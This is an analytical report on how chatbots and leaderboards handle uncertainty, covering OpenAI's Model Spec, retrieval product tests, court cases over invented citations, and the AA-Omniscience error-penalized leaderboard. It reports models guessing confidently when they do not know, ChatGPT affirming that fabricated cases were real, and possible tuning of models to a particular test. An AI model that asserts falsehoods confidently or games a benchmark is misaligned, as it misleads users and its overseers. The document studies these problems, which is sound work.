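### What a chatbot can do instead of refusing

Low confidence need not lead to a refusal. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranks five outcomes from best to worst:

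1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer.

OpenAI's guidance asks the assistant to express uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user does, and to take more care when an error could cost the user money or health. It also discourages giving up easily. When a user asks for the population of Paraguay, the assistant should search the web instead of quoting a figure from memory. On a hard mathematics problem, the guidance classes both "This question is too hard for me" and a confident wrong solution as violations, but a flawed solution in which the assistant points out its doubtful assumption is only a minor issue. When a user asks for the MD5 hash of "gremlin", a string of characters that a model can't reliably compute without a tool, the assistant should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool.

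Suppose a confident answer scores 1 point if right and −3 if wrong, a hedged answer scores 0.6 if right and −0.6 if wrong, and silence scores 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, a confident answer scores 4p − 3 on average and a hedged one scores 1.2p − 0.6. The hedged answer beats silence when p is above 50%, and the confident answer beats the hedged one when p is above about 86%.

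| Probability of being right | Best choice without hedging | Best choice with hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Decline | Decline |
| 50–75% | Decline | Tentative answer |
| 75–86% | Confident answer | Tentative answer |
| Above 86% | Confident answer | Confident answer |

With these values, hedging replaces every refusal at confidence levels between 50% and 75% with a tentative answer the user can use, which should appeal to a company worried about refusals. However, if a benchmark grades answers only as right, wrong or declined, a tentative wrong answer loses as many points as a confident one. Penalizing errors this way pushes developers towards refusals, which users probably like least.

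The Model Spec describes an aim. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it a "north star" and present tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it. OpenAI has also kept revising the document. An August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to the company's *Model Release Notes*.

### Three products that look things up

The test by Do Rosario and colleagues shows how commercial products behave when nobody tells them that errors lose points. The products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds passages in a customer's documents and a language model answers from them. The researchers compared products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, a smaller vendor whose product runs on a Claude model. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai.

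The study used 1,000 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, with one web document collected for each. Every product received the same documents and answered every question three times. Three language models from different companies graded the answers without being shown which product each came from, and all three agreed on 98.9% of the grades.

For 18 questions, the collected document did not contain the answer. The researchers hadn't planned these gaps, but they kept them to test whether a product reports that its documents don't cover a question. With three repeats, each product had 54 chances to decline. The table's share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting correct answers and abstentions.

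| System | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Gap questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with documents | 94.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 12 of 54 |
| Gemini with documents | 96.8% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 53 of 54 |
| CustomGPT.ai with documents | 86.6% | 2.3% | 11.1% | 9 of 54 |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 28.6% | 55.4% | 16.0% | – |

Looking things up reduced both errors and refusals. This is a problem for Xing's argument, which rests on the assumption that a company can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. But the conditions were very favourable. For 98% of the questions, the researchers had supplied a document containing the answer, which a search of the open web won't always find.

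The products differed much more in when they declined than in how often their answers were right. OpenAI's and Google's products both had an instruction to rely on the documents and a phrase for declining, yet Gemini answered all but one of the gap trials. CustomGPT.ai's product declined most often, although it never received the instruction to decline because of an oversight. Its search had returned no sources in 89% of its refusals outside the gap questions.

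On this test, CustomGPT.ai's product declined to answer more of the questions than OpenAI's, by 7.8 percentage points, and still gave slightly more wrong answers. A customer who switched to it from OpenAI's product would have lost correct answers without avoiding errors. In earlier trial runs, CustomGPT.ai's search had found the right answer in a third of the cases where the product failed.

Do Rosario and colleagues scored the products with a penalty of 4 points and then tried other values. They counted every answer to a gap question as wrong, even a true one, because the product had not taken it from the documents. That rule affects the ranking. The table gives the published scores and, after the slash, the scores if true answers to gap questions are counted as correct.

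| Product | L = 1 | L = 4 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.925 / 0.929 | 0.862 / 0.872 | 0.757 / 0.777 |
| Gemini | 0.916 / 0.938 | 0.793 / 0.848 | 0.588 / 0.698 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.840 / 0.844 | 0.767 / 0.777 | 0.645 / 0.665 |

The published scores count true answers to gap questions as wrong. Under that rule, OpenAI leads at every penalty and CustomGPT.ai overtakes Gemini at a penalty of 9. If true answers count as correct, Gemini leads at a penalty of 1 and stays ahead of CustomGPT.ai at every penalty. The published rule makes sense for a law firm that wants answers only from its own files. But a true answer isn't a hallucination, and 33 of Gemini's 53 answers to gap questions were true.

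The other 20 were false. According to do Rosario and colleagues, this habit should do more damage with private documents, since a model can't have learned the terms of a contract it wasn't trained on. That seems likely, though they didn't test it. They also found that nearly all wrong answers outside the gap questions came with retrieved material (98% for CustomGPT.ai and 100% for Gemini), so a source shown beside an answer doesn't necessarily support it.

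### Consumer chatbots with no penalty in the prompt

Consumer chatbots have sometimes declined to answer many questions. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* examined 300 responses to 100 questions about the 2024 British general election. Google's Gemini often declined to answer, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered. Google was presumably being careful about elections, so the refusals reveal little about how its model handled doubt, but they show that a large company accepted many refusals in one area.

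NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, checks whether chatbots repeat false claims from the news. The Decoder reports that by August 2025 the chatbots' refusal rate had dropped to zero. Inflection's chatbot spread false information in 57% of cases, ChatGPT in 40% and Claude in 10%. According to Euronews (2025), NewsGuard found that chatbots had the same weaknesses as in the previous year's audit, even though their developers had announced better accuracy.

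The disappearance of refusals fits Xing's view that companies want their products to answer, but it doesn't establish that motive, because web search also lets chatbots answer more questions about recent news. Claude's low error rate shows that a product could answer every question on this test and still avoid most of the falsehoods.

More recent evidence comes from *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. The charity's staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. They marked the responses to 22 of the questions by hand for factual accuracy, transparency (which includes admitting uncertainty), timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support.

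Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers lacked a warning they needed, which is the "confidence problem" in the report's subtitle. Chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a model was clearly inconsistent.

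Asking a model the same question twice could catch some answers that change from one day to the next, but not an outdated benefit rate that it repeats every time. An error penalty can make the model's answers more cautious only if the model detects that the figure may have changed or looks it up.

### Customers and courts that punish errors

Errors have commercial costs too. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that, among Britons who use AI to find facts, 21% of those who often encounter hallucinations rate their trust in chatbots at 6 or higher on a ten-point scale, compared with 35% of those who rarely or never encounter them. However, the people who often notice hallucinations were still using chatbots despite their lower trust. The survey also doesn't include errors that nobody noticed.

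Professional customers have more to lose. Do Rosario and colleagues describe the understanding behind retrieval products as "answer from my documents or say you cannot". They work for a company that sells such a product, so they have an interest in saying this, but the demand is easy to understand in professions where someone has to sign the work.

A research tool that reports finding no precedent is worth more to a law firm than one that always produces a citation. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by them. When one of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, it had answered yes.

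Businesses can also be liable for what a chatbot tells their customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$812, including interest and fees, because its website chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The conversation was in November 2022, so the chatbot may not have been a language model of the current kind, but the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology.

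In both cases, the user or the business that deployed the chatbot paid. Developers feel the pressure only indirectly, when such customers choose or demand a more careful product. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), radio host Mark Walters sued the developer itself after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he stood accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and the journalist had not believed the claim. A general warning costs much less than teaching a model when to abstain, and a ruling like this gives developers more reason to add a warning than to reduce errors.

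## What happened after public leaderboards began to penalize errors

A leaderboard can put more direct pressure on developers than courts and customers do, and since November 2025 a prominent one has subtracted points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, launched it about ten weeks after the preprint by Kalai and colleagues. The company's launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), repeats the preprint's argument against scoring without a penalty for wrong answers.

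The year since then amounts to an uncontrolled trial of the reform. Every developer could see the new scores, so there is no comparison group, and developers were also changing much else about their models.

### How AA-Omniscience scores answers

The original test had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries. According to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous and easy ones. Models answer from memory, without search. The prompt instructs them to answer only if confident and adds that abstaining is better than being wrong, but the rubric is only partly open because the prompt gives no numerical penalty or confidence threshold.

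Another language model grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "28.0" is wrong, and "25" is partially correct. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and a partially correct answer or an abstention earns 0. The net score is the average number of points per question, multiplied by 100. With this error penalty of 1, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%.

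Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It divides the wrong answers by all the responses that were not fully correct:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + abstained).

The error rate, the share of *all* questions answered wrongly, is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had an accuracy of 57% and a reported hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore answered 0.86 × 43%, or about 37%, of all questions wrongly. If partial answers are ignored, it declined the other 6%.

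At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a program that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus (39% against 36%), but it also answered more incorrectly (about 49% against 31%).

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it removed questions that it had made public or that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Net scores fell by an average of 2 points, which seems small enough to allow rough comparisons across versions. For example, GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51% on the old questions and 50% on the new.

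### What the main developers released

The table converts published results into shares of all questions. The last two columns are calculated, and so are the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.2. Words in brackets are effort settings, which control how long a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Results from | Version | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Declined or partly correct |
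|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 1 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 1 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025–Mar 2026 | 1 | 56% | 88% | 39% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb–Mar 2026 | 1 | 55% | 50% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Apr 2026 | 1 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Oct 2026 | 1.1 | 48% | 4% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Oct 2026 | 1.1 | 58% | 11% | 5% | 37% |
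| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Oct 2026 | 1.1 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Dec 2026 | 1.1 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 9% |

Error rates fell at all three companies, but for different reasons. Google's fell mostly because its models declined to answer more often. Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy as 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's as 55%, but the newer model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Its net score was 17 points higher, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed to less incorrect guessing. Gemini 4 Argon declined far more questions, about half of them.

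The 4.2% hallucination rate most often cited for Gemini 4 Carbon is a share of the questions the model failed to get right. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes the model as hallucinating "4.2% of the time", which sounds like a share of all its answers. The figure also seems to belong to the medium effort setting, for which the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, shows 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives a hallucination rate of 11% and an accuracy of 58% at high effort, so the 4.2% shouldn't be paired with the 58%. Voss puts accuracy at 45% or more, which would mean that Carbon got at most 2.3% of all questions wrong at medium effort, compared with 4.6% at high effort, so it apparently guesses more when it reasons for longer.

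OpenAI's models improved less steadily. GPT-5.5 had an error rate of 37%, down from 49% for GPT-5, because it answered far more questions correctly, but it declined about half as many. GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92%. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) then reported a fall to 51% in September, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Together, these changes roughly halved the share of all questions answered wrongly. For much of the year after its researchers proposed penalizing errors, OpenAI was therefore releasing models that guessed at nearly every question they couldn't answer correctly.

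*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the test. The newer model may not have made more errors, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. If GPT-6 Astra got 60% of all questions right, it got 20% wrong (50% of the remaining 40%). GPT-6.2 Astra would also get about 20% wrong if it got 66% right (59% of the remaining 34%). Some improvement in accuracy is likely, since GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

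Fable 5.2 has a lower error rate than Anthropic's earlier Claude 4.1 Opus (12%, down from 31%) because it answers more questions correctly. But its hallucination rate is higher, at about 57% compared with 48%, which means that when it can't answer correctly, it is slightly more likely to guess than the earlier model was.

Whether Anthropic or Google has the more honest model therefore depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With the leaderboard's penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and Carbon 54. If the same answers were scored with a higher penalty, Carbon would overtake Fable 5.2 at about 3. At a penalty of 9, Carbon would score about 16 and Fable 5.2 about −29. Carbon would be better for uses where errors are dangerous, such as checking drug doses from memory, while Fable 5.2 would be better for lower-stakes uses such as preparing for a quiz.

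The hallucination rate alone is a poor way to rank models, because a model can achieve a very low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, 1%.

### How much abstaining is worth on the main ranking

This penalty also counts on the main leaderboard, which matters because, as Kalai and colleagues observed, few people look beyond it. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index, which news reports often use to name the best model. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%.

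A 5% weight on hallucination rate can be enough to decide the top places. Carbon debuted in first place with 59 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57. Both rivals had hallucination rates of 50%, while Carbon's was 11%. At a 50% rate, Carbon would have lost about 2 points (0.05 × 39), less a fraction of a point for lucky guesses, so its first place depended on answering "I don't know" when it could have guessed.

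The formula can also lower a highly accurate model's score when the model answers more questions correctly and makes no new errors. Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answered an additional 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, which adds 0.10 points to the index. But its wrong answers would now make up 12 of the 20 percentage points it didn't get right, instead of 12 of 21. Its hallucination rate would therefore rise from 57% to 60%, which subtracts 0.14 points, and its index score would fall by about 0.04 points. Replacing the hallucination rate with the error rate over all questions would avoid this.

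The incentive is more sensible for a model in Carbon's position. Under the same formula, replacing an abstention with an answer raises its index score if the answer is more than about 58% likely to be right, which is close to the net score's 50% threshold.

### What developers advertise

Launch announcements lead with the work that models can do, which suggests that hallucination scores have not become a major selling point. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra with results on scientific research tasks, abstract puzzles, mathematics, terminal use and office automation. The headings of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cover professional documents, computer use, coding and cybersecurity before safety. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has a similar order. Franzen (2026) reports in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that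 Google promoted Carbon for cybersecurity and complex software engineering. Even Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the announcement of the model with the large drop in guessing, describes it in the title as a smarter model for complex tasks.

System cards, the safety documents that accompany model releases, put dangerous capabilities first. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers training and internal use, then biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers misuse risks early, and the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's card does the same. This order is reasonable for documents about whether a model is safe to release, but it means that most buyers learn about factual reliability from outside rankings, if at all.

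### Whether the older benchmarks have changed

Among the big accuracy benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam had the best opportunity to adopt a penalty. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, refined it into a set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond, which joined the Intelligence Index in October 2026. But Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* still lists it as scored on plain accuracy, with one attempt per question.

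A multiple-choice version has moved closer to the proposal. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released the second version of its index for decision models, which specialize in tasks such as classifying documents and extracting facts. For questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it added an option to decline to answer, worded in ten different ways. Varying the wording seems wise, since one added line raised abstention from 20% to 91% in Moon's experiments. The index also rewards confidence in right answers and penalizes it in wrong ones. But it does not rank the assistants that most people use.

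The legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 now penalizes invented material in long documents. It gives models 120 private legal tasks, and judges check the results against the source documents. Work that meets every requirement still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This discourages a model from adding a doubtful citation to a good memo, but it may not discourage guessing when the memo is incomplete. If the model can't find a required citation, it could get zero whether it omits the citation or invents one, but the judges might miss an invented one.

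Scoring that penalizes errors has spread since 2025, mostly through new tests and one company's rankings. The best-known accuracy benchmarks have not generally adopted numerical penalties or stated them in their prompts.

### Long answers, conversations and search

A model that declines obscure questions on AA-Omniscience may still invent things when it writes a legal memo. *HalluHard* (2026) tests this more realistic kind of use with 950 multi-turn conversations in law, research, medicine and coding, where an early mistake can affect later replies. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference given for it fails a check or if the content of the source does not support it.

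Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. The researchers chose difficult tasks, so these figures are weak evidence of how often it hallucinates on everyday requests. Opus 4.5 was relatively cautious and declined about a third of SimpleQA's questions without being told that errors would lose points. But its caution on short questions evidently did not prevent many unsupported claims in longer conversations.

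Search helped, but a model using it can still find a real source and attribute something to it that the source doesn't contain. This differs from the errors a model makes when answering from memory, which come from guessing at facts it hasn't learned. AA-Omniscience doesn't measure misattribution to sources because it gives models no tools. Detecting gaps in its knowledge more reliably could still help a model decide when to search. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a model that misreads "MCP" (Model Context Protocol) as "Multi Client Persistence" and searches for that. A model that detected its uncertainty might first request clarification or try a broader search.

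The main difficulty with transferring the score itself is that a long reply is rarely just right, wrong or an abstention. It may contain 20 claims, of which 17 are true, one is false and two are half true, and it may leave out something important. There are several ways of turning this into a score, and each creates its own incentive:

- If one false claim makes the whole reply wrong, length becomes dangerous. A reply with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has only a 36% chance of containing no error.
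- If the score is the share of claims that are false, padding helps. Two false claims out of ten give a rate of 20%, but adding 20 obvious truths lowers it to under 7% without removing either falsehood.
- If each true claim earns a point and each false one loses a point, padding helps even more.

Abstention is also harder to see in a long answer, where a model can leave out a doubtful claim instead of saying "I don't know", as it would in a short one. The reader may not notice the omission, and a grader may count it as a failure. GPT-6.2 Sol lost 14 points on a test of software questions because, according to Artificial Analysis, it was more likely than its predecessor to omit key facts. Nothing indicates that caution caused those omissions, but a model that became more cautious would lose points in the same way. To score long answers fairly, a test would need to list what a good answer must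 include and check every claim the model makes. It would probably also need different penalties for a wrong date and an invented court case.

Rankings may not carry over between types of hallucination either. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares what models claim with a reference world whose contents the researchers know. On its hardest grid-world tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average hallucination rate of 17.1%, among the lowest and slightly below that of Claude Opus 4.6. Yet GPT-5.5 guessed at 86% of the AA-Omniscience questions it couldn't answer correctly, which suggests that describing a world accurately and admitting ignorance of an obscure fact are largely separate skills.

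There is some reason to expect transfer when developers train for it. The model that Chen and colleagues trained to avoid contradicting web documents wrote biographies with fewer than half as many claims but almost as many true ones. However, the model was small, and its reward was designed for longer text. There is no comparable result here for the models whose AA-Omniscience scores improved most. The HalluHard figures for Opus 4.5 predate those improvements, so they can't show how much of the progress carries over.

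Figures from actual use are even harder to interpret. Voss cites a public tracker that by June 2026 had listed 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations, up from about 200 a year earlier. More lawyers were using AI and more judges were looking for fabrications, so the error rate could have fallen while the number of cases rose. Still, the count is no evidence that better scores had solved the problem for lawyers.

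### What could have caused the fall in errors

Error rates may have fallen because models know more, because developers have trained them to abstain more sensibly, or because developers have tuned them to this particular test. The last two explanations can overlap, and either could be a response to the new scoring.

Better knowledge explains most of Anthropic's improvement and the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In both cases, accuracy rose sharply while the models became no more willing to decline to answer. Developers wanted more knowledgeable models long before anyone penalized errors, so the penalty explains little of this improvement. Better knowledge can't explain the change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, where accuracy stayed flat and errors fell by about 16 points. It can explain only a small part of the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

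Those two cases look more like the result of new training or settings. One hint that GPT-6 Astra's change went beyond the leaderboard is that the model also did much better than its predecessor on OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark. Tuning to AA-Omniscience alone probably wouldn't explain that improvement, since the internal benchmark seems to test claims about the model's own abilities. The later rise to 59% would also be surprising if OpenAI were determined to do well on this measure. Google's case is more ambiguous, because its model declined half of all questions under a prompt recommending abstention and might behave quite differently without it.

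It is hard to tell from the timing whether the leaderboard led developers to change their models. Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared three months after the leaderboard, which is long enough to change post-training but short enough that the work may have begun earlier. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26% when the benchmark launched, before any developer could respond to it, so Anthropic evidently had other reasons to make its models decline to answer.

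Artificial Analysis keeps its main question set private, which makes the answers hard to memorize. Scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 are closely correlated (0.991 across 86 models). This is limited evidence against tuning, because the company selected the new public set to match the private one, and the comparison dates from that set's launch. Even without the questions, a developer could train a model to decline whenever a prompt in this style asks for a short, precise fact.

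A few further tests would distinguish much better between the explanations. Artificial Analysis could run the private questions twice more, once telling models to always guess and once without mentioning abstention. The forced guesses would show how much each model knows. If Carbon's error rate stayed near 5% when the prompt didn't mention abstention, its caution would be a default. If the rate jumped to 30%, users who don't tell it that it can abstain would get little benefit. Running Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Carbon on HalluHard would show whether the caution extends to long conversations.

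Developers could supply the rest of the evidence. They have versions of each model from before and after post-training, so they could measure which stage reduced the guessing. They also know why they made the change that reduced it. Test results can't show this, because a general improvement in honesty would look the same whether it was prompted by the leaderboards, by customer complaints, or by researchers who wanted it anyway. A dated record of a company rejecting a more accurate candidate model because another had a better net score would show that the new scoring influenced the company's choice.
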